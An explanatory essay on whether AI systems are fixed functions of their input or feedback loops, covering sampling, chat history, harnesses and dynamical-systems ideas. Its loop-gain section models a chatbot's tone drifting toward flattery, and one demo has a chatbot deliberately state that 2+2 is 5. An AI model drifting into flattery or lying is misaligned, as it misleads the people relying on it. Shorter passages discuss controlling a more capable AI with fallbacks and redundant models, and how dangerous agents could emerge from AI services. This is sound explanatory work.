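# Whether AI systems behave as fixed input-output functions, and how reused outputs alter their behaviour

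## What a language model computes, and how its output becomes input

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, and "agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and those numbers stay the same while people use it. Many engineers therefore describe an AI system as a function that turns input text into output text and can be tested one request at a time. Other researchers point out that this output very often becomes input again, and they study what happens over many rounds, where a small tendency might build up, cancel out, cycle or level off. Most of the evidence concerns language models, and much of it comes from small models and from recent preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

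### From text to a probability for every next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model receives "strawberry" as one or more token numbers rather than as ten letters, which is why models long miscounted its r's.

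The model then puts the token numbers through many layers of arithmetic. What the arithmetic does depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of each later one, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different values from "bank" after "deposited money". Out of the last layer comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature, then

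p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/τ)

A toy case from Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, shows the formula at work. The text so far is "The dog chased", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The formula then yields these probabilities:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
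|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2, but the scores do not give those values.)

The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. At zero temperature the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The same input should then always give the same output, though running services do not always achieve this. Temperature does not change the weights or the scores. So if a language model is a function, its value is the full set of probabilities, and chance enters only when the software draws from them.

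The model's context is everything it receives for this computation: the developer's instructions, the user's words, any documents the software has fetched, and the model's own earlier outputs if the software sends them back. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, Barolo gives it as 400,000 tokens, including the reply. Text that the software leaves out can affect the reply only through the parts of it that the remaining text repeats.

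What a user types does not change the model's weights while the model is responding. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) quotes an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, who described the model as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and that never changes once loaded. Companies issue new weights centrally, at intervals that Krishnamurthy puts at weeks to months.

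### Two loops in an ordinary chat

A call is one run of the model on one input, yielding one output. In a chat service, that output is a whole reply made up of many tokens. After drawing each token, the software appends it to the text and runs the longer text through the same weights to get the next set of probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 rounds, and from the second round on, the input contains the model's own output.

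At temperature 1, the toy model picks "car" about one time in ten. It then computes what follows "The dog chased car", since plain sampling has no step that removes a word once it has been chosen. Krishnamurthy suggests that false statements can spread through a reply in this way. A wrong but plausible token enters the context and later tokens build on it, while the model has no strong tendency either to correct the error or to magnify it. This interpretation is based on how such networks propagate small changes, and the review includes no experiment of its own to test it.

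In practice, the software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it computes only what the newest token adds. Krishnamurthy treats this cache as the state of the process, meaning whatever one step carries over to the next. The current cache and the token drawn determine the next cache exactly. The cache saves computation but adds no information, since the software could rebuild it from the weights and the text.

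The other loop runs from one reply to the next, as a two-turn chat shows. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gives the exact text of such a chat. The user first types "Hi there!". In call 1, the model receives a marker that opens a turn, the label "user", the words "Hi there!" and a marker that closes the turn, followed by another opening marker and the label "assistant". The input ends there, and the model continues it with "Nice to meet you!".

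Next the user types "Can I ask a question?". The input for call 2 starts with the entire input of call 1, which ends with the label "assistant". The words *Nice to meet you!* and a closing marker follow. The software then adds an opening marker, the label "user", the new question, a closing marker, another opening marker, and the label "assistant". Call 2 contains eleven words of conversation. The model generated the four in italics during call 1, and the user wrote the other seven. The software added the labels and the markers around the user's words.

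Hugging Face stresses that chat models only continue a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves off the final marker and label that show where the model's reply begins, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The conversation history has to be sent to the model with every call because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on Claude, has an almost identical example in which the input grows from 12 tokens in the first call to 30 in the second. By default, the programmer's software stores the conversation and resends all of it. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the history on its servers for a short time, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it.

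Programmers can also write the "assistant" messages in the history themselves. The model receives the same tokens in the same positions whether it generated a sentence earlier or a programmer typed it. Experimenters can therefore insert text into the model's side of a conversation and see how the next reply changes.

### The model and the system around it

The software described so far adds markers, draws tokens, stores the history and selects what to send. To distinguish it from the trained network, people usually speak of a model and a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms and found the boundary between them unclear. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the network's architecture, and that a system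 consists of the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act likewise treats a model as an essential component of an AI system but not as a system on its own. ChatGPT is a system in this sense because it combines a model from OpenAI's GPT series with standing instructions, safety filters and tools for memory.

The software around a language model can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules by trying things. At first, the software that ran the test, its "harness", discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3% on the public games. When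 OpenAI kept the reasoning in the context and had the software summarise old history instead of dropping it, the same model scored 38.3%.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found a gap in the same direction with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same setting. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

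In each comparison the model stayed the same, but the software changed how much of the model's history, including its earlier reasoning, went into its input. The software began keeping the reasoning and condensing the history at the same time, so the separate effects of these changes can't be determined from the scores. The scores do show that a test result depends on both the model and how its history is fed back to it.

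### Replace and append

The rule for building the next input from the last output is the update rule. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a single-author preprint that mostly uses OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, describes a loop of calls in three parts. There is a state X, the text the model can see at a given step. There is the model, which generates an output Y from it, partly by chance. And there is the update rule, which makes the next state out of X and Y. The two simplest rules are

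replace: X(t+1) = Y(t)

append: X(t+1) = X(t) followed by Y(t)

An ordinary chat appends the model's output to the input, along with the user's new message. Under "replace", call 2 of the example above would have contained "Nice to meet you!" but not the greeting that prompted it. That would be odd in a chat, but it is a natural way to revise a text. For example, someone might ask a model to paraphrase a paragraph, then paraphrase the result, and so on, showing it only the latest version each time. If the second version drops a date, later versions can recover it only by a guess. Under "append", the original paragraph stays in the input with all the later versions, so the model can still copy the date.

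Working systems often fall between the two. They may keep a rolling window of recent text, keep a few instructions in place and drop older text, or replace old history with a summary, which is usually also a model's output. In one version of Kaplanski's experiments, the software appended every output but kept only the last 12,000 characters, and text he had inserted into the loop left the window within 10 to 15 steps. An append loop with a short window thus comes to resemble a replace loop, because old material survives only if newer text repeats it.

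The update rule also affects what an experiment on a loop can prove. If a researcher inserts a passage into a replace loop in place of the model's output, the passage becomes the next state. The researcher caused that change, so it shows little about how readily the model would have changed course. For this reason, Kaplanski attributes a loop's stability to the model and the update rule jointly. This point follows from the definitions and does not depend on how well his measurements on gpt-4o-mini carry over to larger models.

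### Where an output can return

Chat history is only one of the places in which a model's output can turn up again as input. The main ones, roughly from the quickest to the slowest, are these:

- The same reply, where each token becomes input for the next one.
- The conversation, when the software resends the history at the next turn.
- Another model. An agent can start a second agent with an empty history, hand it part of a task and take back only a summary. The pattern appears in sysdesign-wiki's *Agent loop over a stateless LLM*, which draws on a 2025 post by the cloud company Fly.io. The second agent's output is then part of the first agent's context.
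- The user's next message. People quote a reply, argue with it or take up its wording, so that some of the output comes back by way of a person.
- A stored memory. ChatGPT's memory feature, as Willison described it in 2024, allows the model to record a short note, such as the user's name or a preference, and the software then adds the note to the context of later conversations. Starting a new chat clears the conversation and leaves the notes in place.
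- A training set. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 samples generated by its flagship model to train smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, as Barolo recounts. Krishnamurthy also counts text that a model has generated itself among the data companies may use when they update that same model.

Only training changes any weights. Along every other route the weights stay as they were and the context changes.

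Nobody disputes that a model's weights stay fixed during a call, but people disagree about whether predicting its behaviour requires studying the individual call or the loop in which its outputs become inputs.

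## The case for treating an AI system as a fixed function

In programming, a pure function is code whose output depends only on its input and that changes nothing else when it runs. Code that adds two numbers is pure, but code that reports how many times it has been used is not, because its output depends on a stored count. A developer's blog post, *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* (2025), describes a language model as "a pure function that takes a blob of text as input" and returns another. On this view, the continuity of a conversation comes entirely from the software that stores the messages.

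### A model without memory

Willison, a programmer, recommends thinking of language models as "stateless function calls", meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. Some people had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot. He considers this a waste of time, because a new chat starts from the same weights and an empty history. He also says that starting a new chat may help when one has gone wrong, because the mistakes were in the old history.

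The programmer Thomas Ptacek makes the point with a 15-line chatbot in *You Should Write An Agent*, which Fly.io published in November 2025. The program resends the conversation history to GPT-5 at every turn. Ptacek calls the model "a stateless black box" and the conversation an illusion that people cast on themselves. Willison (2025) agreed with him that a simple loop of this kind, with tools added, is now the natural first exercise in AI programming.

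Ptacek then gave the chatbot two histories. One began with an instruction to be Alph, who only tells the truth, and the other with an instruction to be Ralph, who only tells lies. At each turn the code picked one history at random to send, then added the reply to both. When Ptacek typed "What's 2+2", the chatbot answered 4. When he asked whether it was sure, it replied that it absolutely was, and that the answer was 5. The same model had received two different texts, and nothing in it changed between the calls, although a person who answered this way would seem to have changed their mind.

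People who call a model a function often make two claims at once. The mathematical claim is that every call applies the same map from inputs to outputs. The engineering claim is that developers can specify and check the system's behaviour as they would with ordinary software. The engineering claim does not follow from the mathematical one, and most serious objections concern only the engineering claim.

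### The mathematical claim

If W stands for the weights and x for the context, the model computes a list of probabilities p = f(x; W), with the same f and W in every call. Sampling can produce different words from the same context, but the random draw can count as part of the input. In the toy example above, at temperature 1, the software can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and choose "cat" if u is below 0.66, "ball" if it is between 0.66 and 0.90, and "car" otherwise. The chosen word is then a function y = F(x, u), apart from small variations in how real servers do the arithmetic.

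This treatment of chance is standard in computer science. Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, illustrates it with an ancient ruler-and-compass construction. To draw a tangent to a circle from a point outside it, one draws a second circle that cuts the first in two places, picks either crossing point, and draws a line through it. The instructions do not specify which crossing point to pick, so Gurevich treats the procedure as deterministic and the choice as an input from an external "oracle", which might give a different answer if consulted again. He also accepts that one could widen the notion of an algorithm to include chance, which would still leave the procedure itself fixed.

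The claim that an AI system is a fixed function is mathematically correct, and it corrects the common belief that chatbots learn from each conversation. But it is quite weak, because it holds for any program whose code does not change. It also puts almost no limit on what the function does, since a fixed function can give opposite answers to two questions that differ only by a comma.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, a blog post of November 2025, tries to draw broader conclusions from the view that a language model is a fixed function. He was answering the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had said on a podcast that a language model runs little experiments to discover what to say, much as a baby does. Newport replies that the same unchanging network produces every word ChatGPT writes. He grants that such a network can encode a great deal of understanding, but argues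 that a deployed model cannot run experiments, want anything, plan or learn, and that it has no ongoing computation and no model of the world that it can update. He concludes that it certainly isn't conscious.

Fixed weights rule out part of Weinstein's comparison, because a baby's brain changes as it listens and the model's weights do not. The rest of Newport's list doesn't follow so easily from fixed weights. Ptacek gave his chatbot a tool for checking whether a computer on the internet responds, then asked it to describe the connection to Google. The model requested checks of three Google addresses and summarized the results, although Ptacek had written no code telling it to try several. Whether or not this counts as an "experiment", the system gathered information it lacked and used it in its answer, with the weights unchanged. A reader made a similar objection under Newport's post, saying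 that agents are such models running in a feedback loop and fit Weinstein's description better than a lone model does. Newport's conclusion about consciousness also depends on the premise that consciousness requires ongoing computation or changing weights, which he does not argue for.

### The engineering claim and Manheim's objection

David Manheim argued against the engineering claim in 2024, saying that AI is not software. He did not dispute that software creates and runs the model, but he compared AI to a video meeting, which also runs on software. Nobody looks for a faulty line of code when a meeting goes badly, or writes tests in advance to check that it will go well.

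Manheim argues that people make, test and repair language models differently from ordinary software. A programmer decides what a program should do and writes the instructions. For a language model, developers choose a network structure and training data, and an algorithm then produces a huge set of numbers that no human has chosen or even looked at. Programmers can write unit tests, which check that one part of a program gives the expected result in a given case. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a new model should and should not do, so developers try it on benchmarks, often ones designed for people, and expect some failures. When ordinary software fails, a programmer can find the faulty instruction and change it. When a model fails, developers usually train it further or reword its instructions, then see what happens.

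Several readers objected that Manheim oversimplified how software works. Running a model means executing code at every step, including the code that generates the random numbers. Ordinary programs also contain data that no programmer wrote by hand, and they may behave randomly. Many of their bugs come from unforeseen combinations of code, data and hardware. One critic added that developers can write unit tests for a model by setting the temperature and fixing the random number generator's seed, and that a benchmark is a test with some randomness in it.

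These replies refute the title claim that AI isn't software, and Manheim had already allowed that in a certain sense it is. They are weaker against his point about specification. Suppose a developer fixes the random numbers and checks that a model refuses a particular dangerous request. The test shows what happens with that exact wording. With an ordinary program, the developer could also read the code to see which other requests it would treat the same way. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's billions of weights, so the developer has to try other wordings and estimate a failure rate.

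Another reader offered a friendlier correction. Weights are data, but unlike wedding photographs, they are run on other data, as programs are. All software is a setting of switches, but describing it that way explains little about programming. Similarly, AI may be a new layer on top of software that needs its own methods. This seems the most reasonable reading of Manheim's case, and it leaves open how good those methods can be.

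### Carrying reliability over from testing

The best defence of the engineering claim relies on statistics rather than on reading the code. A reader in the same discussion, who approached AI as a problem in systems engineering, proposed treating a trained model as one more part with a measured failure rate. Engineers who design a car's steering do not assume that any part works every time. They measure how often each part fails, then add backup parts until multiplying the probabilities shows that the whole system is safe enough.

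A model's failure rate, the probability that it gives a wrong output, depends on its weights and on the distribution of its inputs, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. If both are the same in use as in testing, the failure rate is the same too, even if nobody understands how the weights produce the outputs. For example, if a model fails on 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, its true failure rate is between about 1.3% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence. The same range applies in use as long as neither the weights nor the distribution changes.

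Conventional software around the model can help keep that condition true. The reader suggested that when this software detects unfamiliar inputs or low confidence, it should hand control to a simpler and safer procedure, such as one that stops a robot. It could also run several models at once and act only where they agree. If two models each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in only one case in 10,000. The reader thought that engineers could control even a far more intelligent AI in this way, as long as its weights were frozen, its inputs were familiar and the simulation used to test it was realistic.

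Models that have learned from much the same text are unlikely to fail independently, and two copies of one model will tend to fail on the same inputs. The condition on the distribution matters more for loops. In a single call, the inputs come from outside, and a tester can collect a sample of them. By the thirtieth turn of a conversation, the context includes 29 of the model's own replies. If testers used short prompts written by people, that context may be unlike anything in the test, even though nobody has attacked the system and the user has done nothing unusual.

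The engineer can answer this well by making the whole conversation the unit of testing. If testers sample complete thirty-turn conversations, with users like the real ones, the same argument applies as for single calls. The weights are still frozen, and the measured rate still carries over to real use. Testing becomes slower and more expensive, and results for thirty turns do not automatically extend to three hundred.

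An AI system is easier to treat as a fixed function when it runs for a limited time. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a general account of advanced AI around such limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he objects that studies of highly capable AI usually picture it as a single rational agent with goals, an idea that comes from idealised models of human decision makers. He prefers to start from what AI developers build. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes AI systems as performing services in "bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* adds bounded results to the definition and contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period. For instance, a translation service receives a document, returns a translation and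 stops.

A service that stops after one task has a short history, so testers can examine nearly everything it does. Drexler's picture therefore fits the engineering claim well. But developers set these limits and can remove them, or connect services so that each one's output becomes another's input. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler says he meant to add to concerns about agents, not dismiss them. He expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services.

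### Rewriting memory as history

A chatbot or an agent has memory, even though its model has none. Such a system can still be treated as a function, usually by counting its whole history as the input. For example, a bank account answers the request "balance?" with 100 after a deposit of 100, and with 70 after a later withdrawal of 30. The same request gets different answers, but each answer is a function of the complete list of requests since the account opened.

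The same step works for any system with a state. Suppose that a system in state s receives an input x, gives the output g(s, x) and moves to the new state h(s, x). If it starts in state s(0), its first two outputs are

y(0) = g(s(0), x(0))

y(1) = g(h(s(0), x(0)), x(1))

and the later ones follow in the same way. Each output depends only on the starting state and the inputs up to that point. The intermediate states have dropped out, because anyone who knows the earlier inputs can work them out.

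An ordinary chat can be treated as a fixed function because the software resends the history at every turn. The inputs are the user's messages, any documents or search results the software fetched, and the random numbers used in sampling. The model's earlier replies don't need to be counted as inputs, because the weights and the other inputs determine them. If the software shortens or summarises old messages, its rule for doing so is part of the function.

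The computer scientist Peter Wegner denied that interactive systems in general can be treated as fixed functions. His argument used the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936, which follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can compute. Wegner (1995), in *Tutorial Notes*, defined an "interaction machine" as a Turing machine that can also read new input while it runs, and claimed that it can do more than any computable function. In 1997 he argued that a Turing machine has all its input on the tape at the start, whereas the outside world can always add to any finite record of an interactive system's input. For example, the input to an airline's booking system is never complete.

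Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Wegner was using "computability" in a markedly different sense from the classical one, and that the thesis survived his criticism. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students who had reviewed his article, is harsher. It says that claiming one class of machines is strictly more powerful than another requires a proof and formal definitions, and that Wegner gave no proof and did not formally define an interactive system. It adds that his distinction depends on what the model includes. Two interacting programs modelled together form an algorithmic system by Wegner's own account, but if the model includes only one and treats the other as the environment, that same program becomes an interaction machine.

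Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) give the most concrete reply in *Are there new models of computation?*, which answers a later paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They imagine a computer that learns from what people type, while a device records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's life, someone feeds the tape to an identical second computer with the same starting program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, but it gets all its input from a tape, as Turing's machine does. They add that programmers have long used such recordings for testing.

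Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to give a Turing machine a lasting memory. They take a machine with separate tapes for input, output and working notes. Wherever its program would halt, they make it return to its starting state and read more input. Its notes stay on the working tape and affect what it does next. The modified machine is still a Turing machine, but it never halts.

Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, mocks the dispute by proposing a computer that can toast bread. Nobody claimed that a Turing machine could hold a conversation without a device for sending and receiving messages, just as nobody claimed it could make toast without a toaster. The critics are right about what machines can compute. Reading new input during a computation does not refute the Church–Turing thesis, and a system with memory is still a function of its history.

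### Which histories will occur

Treating an AI system as a fixed function keeps every output the system gives, and anyone with the weights, software, inputs and random numbers can reproduce a past conversation exactly. It does not give the probability of any particular history. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens, so nobody can test them all, and a tester has to know which ones will arise.

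Cockshott and Michaelson's recording is available only after the conversation has ended, and it may stop being useful for testing if the system changes. Suppose a chatbot recommends a train and the user asks when it leaves. If developers replay the user's messages to a new version that recommends a bus, the question about the train no longer makes sense, and a real user would have asked something else. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, a 2002 paper that defends Wegner's side, correctly points out that output can influence later input. But it wrongly infers that interactive systems can solve a wider class of problems than Turing machines.

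Wegner's best example is a person who knows no chess but plays two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. This person can expect to win half the games. Copying is about the simplest function there is, and a complete test of it would take a minute. That test would not measure the quality of the chess, which comes entirely from the opponents.

Even the critics partly accept this point. The University of Edinburgh feedback calls it clearly interesting to study systems that people can only partly understand because the systems interact with their environment. One commenter on Aaronson's post accepts that Turing machines can simulate every form of interaction, but finds them inconvenient for studying it because the details of the encoding obscure the interesting questions. Cockshott and Michaelson concede that input removes a limit on the information a computer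 can produce. If a computer starts with a blank disk and a program of 2^19 bits (64 kilobytes) and takes no input, everything it ever stores or prints contains at most 2^19 + 1 bits of information, however long it runs. A computer that reads from a keyboard or a network has no such limit. Similarly, a model that receives only its own output can add nothing except random draws to what its weights, software and starting text already contain, whereas a user can supply a fact that was in none of them.

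If a loop takes no outside input, the function and the update rule determine the probability of every history, but people generally have to run the loop to find those probabilities. People also need to know how users respond when the loop includes them.

Two systems with the same test score can produce very different results when they revise their own output repeatedly. Suppose that two systems each revise a document 100 times, and that each has a 1% chance of introducing an error whenever the current version is correct. System A has a 50% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, while system B never corrects one. After 100 steps, about 2% of A's documents contain an error, compared with about 63% of B's. Both systems apply a fixed function throughout, and both score 99% on a test that uses only correct documents. To tell them apart, a tester must also give them documents that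 already contain errors, or have them revise their own output repeatedly.

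## The case for studying the loop as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that turns each state into the next one. As a formula,

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

where x(t) is the state after t steps and F is the rule. In a loop of model calls, the state is the text that the software carries forward, and F combines the model, its instructions and the update rule. People who study AI systems in this way agree that F stays fixed. They ask where applying F again and again leads.

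The two systems that revised documents 100 times are a simple case. Let x be the share of documents that contain an error. At each step, system A adds an error to 1% of the correct documents and repairs half of the faulty ones, which gives

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.01·(1 − x(t)) = 0.49·x(t) + 0.01

System B repairs nothing, so its formula is x(t+1) = 0.99·x(t) + 0.01. Both formulas give 0.01 from x = 0, so the different results after 100 steps come entirely from the multipliers 0.49 and 0.99.

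### Loop gain

Both formulas have the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b. The number b is the push that every step adds, and a is the part of the existing displacement that survives the step. Suppose that x measures how far a chatbot's tone has moved from neutral towards flattery, that it starts at 0, and that b is 0.1. The outcome then depends on a:

| Step | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
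| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0 |

With a = 0.8, the tone levels off at the value x* that satisfies x* = a·x* + b. This gives x* = b/(1 − a) = 0.5, five times the one-step shift. With a = 1, the tone shifts by another 0.1 at each step, and with a = 1.1, each shift is larger than the one before. With a = −1, each step reverses the existing displacement and adds the push again, so the tone alternates between 0.1 and 0.

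Engineers call *a* the loop gain. It is the factor that multiplies a disturbance on each trip around a feedback loop. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because the gain is above 1, so the sound comes back louder than it went in. A gain between −1 and 0 works as a correction. With *a* = −0.8, the tone swings up and down before settling at about 0.06, less than the shift from a single step.

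A loop can recover from everything an experimenter inserts and still drift a long way by itself. Suppose a = 0.8 and someone inserts a single flattering passage that raises x by 0.2. Ten steps later, only 0.02 of that increase remains, but the tone still ends up at 0.5 because the push b acts at every step.

A tester could find the slope a without running the loop. One call from x = 0 gives 0.1 and one from x = 0.5 gives 0.5, so a = 0.8. Defenders of the fixed-function view can fairly say that single calls are enough, provided that some start from displaced states. This works when one number describes the state and the rule is a straight line. With real text, the tester usually doesn't know which displaced states the loop will produce.

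### Fixed points, cycles and basins

Few real quantities follow a straight line for long. For example, a share cannot exceed 100%, so its growth in a loop with a gain of 1.1 must eventually slow.

Suppose that a loop repeatedly rewrites a long text and that x is the share of British rather than American spellings. For each word in the new version, the program looks at three randomly chosen words in the old one and follows the majority. The share in the new version is then F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. From 45% British spellings, the share goes to 43%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8%, 2% and 0.1%. From 55%, it rises toward 100% in the same way. No real model works like this, but language models do tend to continue patterns in their context.

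A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged, and this loop has three, at 0%, 50% and 100%. Any disturbance at 50% moves the loop away from that point. The fixed points at 0% and 100% are attractors, because the loop returns to them after a small disturbance. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. The basin of 0%, the all-American text, is everything below 50%.

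A cycle is a list of states that the loop visits in turn, like 0 and 0.1 in the table above. That cycle is not an attractor, because a disturbance from 0 to 0.02 leaves the loop alternating between 0.02 and 0.08 forever. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms to describe repeated paraphrasing and reports two-state cycles that survive disturbances.

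Two spelling loops that start at 49% and 51% end up as far apart as possible. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this kind of sensitivity. If two runs start a small distance d(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt)

Small differences grow when λ is positive and die out when it is negative. For the linear loop, λ is the natural logarithm of the absolute value of a, so it is about −0.22 for a = 0.8 and 0.10 for a = 1.1. A loop can also be sensitive in some states and stable in others. In the spelling loop, small differences near 50% grow by half at each step, while those near 0% and 100% shrink.

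### Contraction

Some loops have only one possible destination. F is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that, for every pair of states x and y,

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · distance(x, y)

A contraction F cannot have two fixed points, because it would leave both in place, while the definition requires the distance between them to shrink. As long as the space of states has no gaps, F must have a fixed point. If the loop's first step covers a distance of 1 and k is 0.8, the next step covers at most 0.8, the one after that at most 0.64, and all the steps together at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The loop therefore converges to a fixed point, and since there is only one, it converges to the same point from every start.

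The factor k has to be the same for all pairs. The rule F(x) = x + 1/(1 + x), for x of 0 or more, brings any two states closer together but has no fixed point, because it always makes x larger.

A paraphrasing loop could be a contraction at most within one basin, such as the paraphrases of one sentence. If it were a contraction over all texts, it would eventually turn a recipe and a rental contract into the same paragraph, which nobody expects. Even within one basin, contraction would be hard to prove. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, points out that classical stability theorems rely on conditions that nobody can verify for a prompt and a large neural network.

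Tacheny uses "contractive" in a weaker sense. He converts each text in a run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for stretches in which these representations stay close together. He calls a loop contractive if it eventually stays in one such cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among several, and exploratory if it never settles. His definition concerns one run at a time, whereas a contraction concerns every pair of runs. A loop could therefore be contractive in his sense from every starting text and still end in thousands of different clusters, depending on the text.

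### From "Simulators" to semiotic physics

People began applying these ideas to language models largely through blog posts. In 2022 a writer known as janus published "Simulators", which compares a language model to the laws of physics. It calls the model a simulator and the characters and events in its text "simulacra". The same laws can produce a kind person or a cruel one, depending on the starting conditions, so one character's abilities are little evidence of what the model can do.

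Jan K added the mathematics in January 2023, in *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, a self-described exploratory post partly written by a language model. It starts with a small experiment in which Jan K had ada, a small OpenAI model, simulate coin flips by restricting its output to the tokens "0" and "1". A fair coin's flips are independent, but once ada had produced the same token four or five times in a row, it kept predicting that token with a probability close to 1.

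The post also defines Lyapunov exponents for text, using a measure of how similar two passages are in meaning. According to Jan K, the opening of a news broadcast has a lower exponent than a story prompt that begins with random characters, and the opening of a Shakespeare poem has a lower one still. These are illustrations rather than measurements. Distances between texts have a minimum and a maximum, so they can grow or shrink exponentially for only a limited number of steps.

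Readers found serious mistakes in the first version. It claimed that the probability of any particular continuation falls to zero as the continuation gets longer, which is false for a model that repeats "0" with ever greater certainty. Jan K corrected this in February by adding the condition that every token's probability stays at least a fixed margin below 1.

In March 2023, Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* described the loop in more standard terms, as a Markov chain. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* later extended the idea beyond the text window. If people learn an explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in blogs and papers, a later model may train on their writing, so the model and the world form one dynamical system.

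### Adding chance

When the software samples, a state no longer has a single successor. A Markov chain is a process in which the current state fixes the probabilities of all possible next states, regardless of earlier states. Whether a language-model loop is a Markov chain depends on what counts as the state. Jan K called each token a state, and several readers objected. If a model writes the digits of pi, 3.1415, the first 1 is followed by a 4 and the second by a 5, so the latest token is not enough to predict the next one. *A note on semiotic physics*, a follow-up post, treats the whole growing text as the state and compares it to the tape of a Turing machine.

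Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues worked out this version in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and credited Nardo's post with a similar idea. Their states are all the texts that fit in the context window. At each step the software appends a token, and once the window is full it also drops the oldest one. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The loop can move from 011 only to 110 or 111.

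The researchers trained a small model on this case, using a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depended on the three before it. They then calculated the model's stationary distribution, which assigns each state a probability that another step leaves unchanged. This distribution is also a fixed point, although the text itself keeps changing. Zekri and colleagues prove that a chain of this kind has only one stationary distribution and that the chain approaches it from every prompt.

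The small model approached its stationary distribution much faster at higher temperatures. It came close in 30 steps at temperature 2 and in 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

For a window of K tokens, they also prove that after n steps no probability differs from its stationary value by more than

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. The formula comes from a contraction argument applied to probabilities, and it is of no practical use for a large model. Nardo puts the number of full windows for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at about 10^9628. Since the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, the smallest can't exceed 10^−9628. The formula thus guarantees convergence only after more than 10^9628 steps. Real convergence may be much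 faster, but the proof gives no way of knowing.

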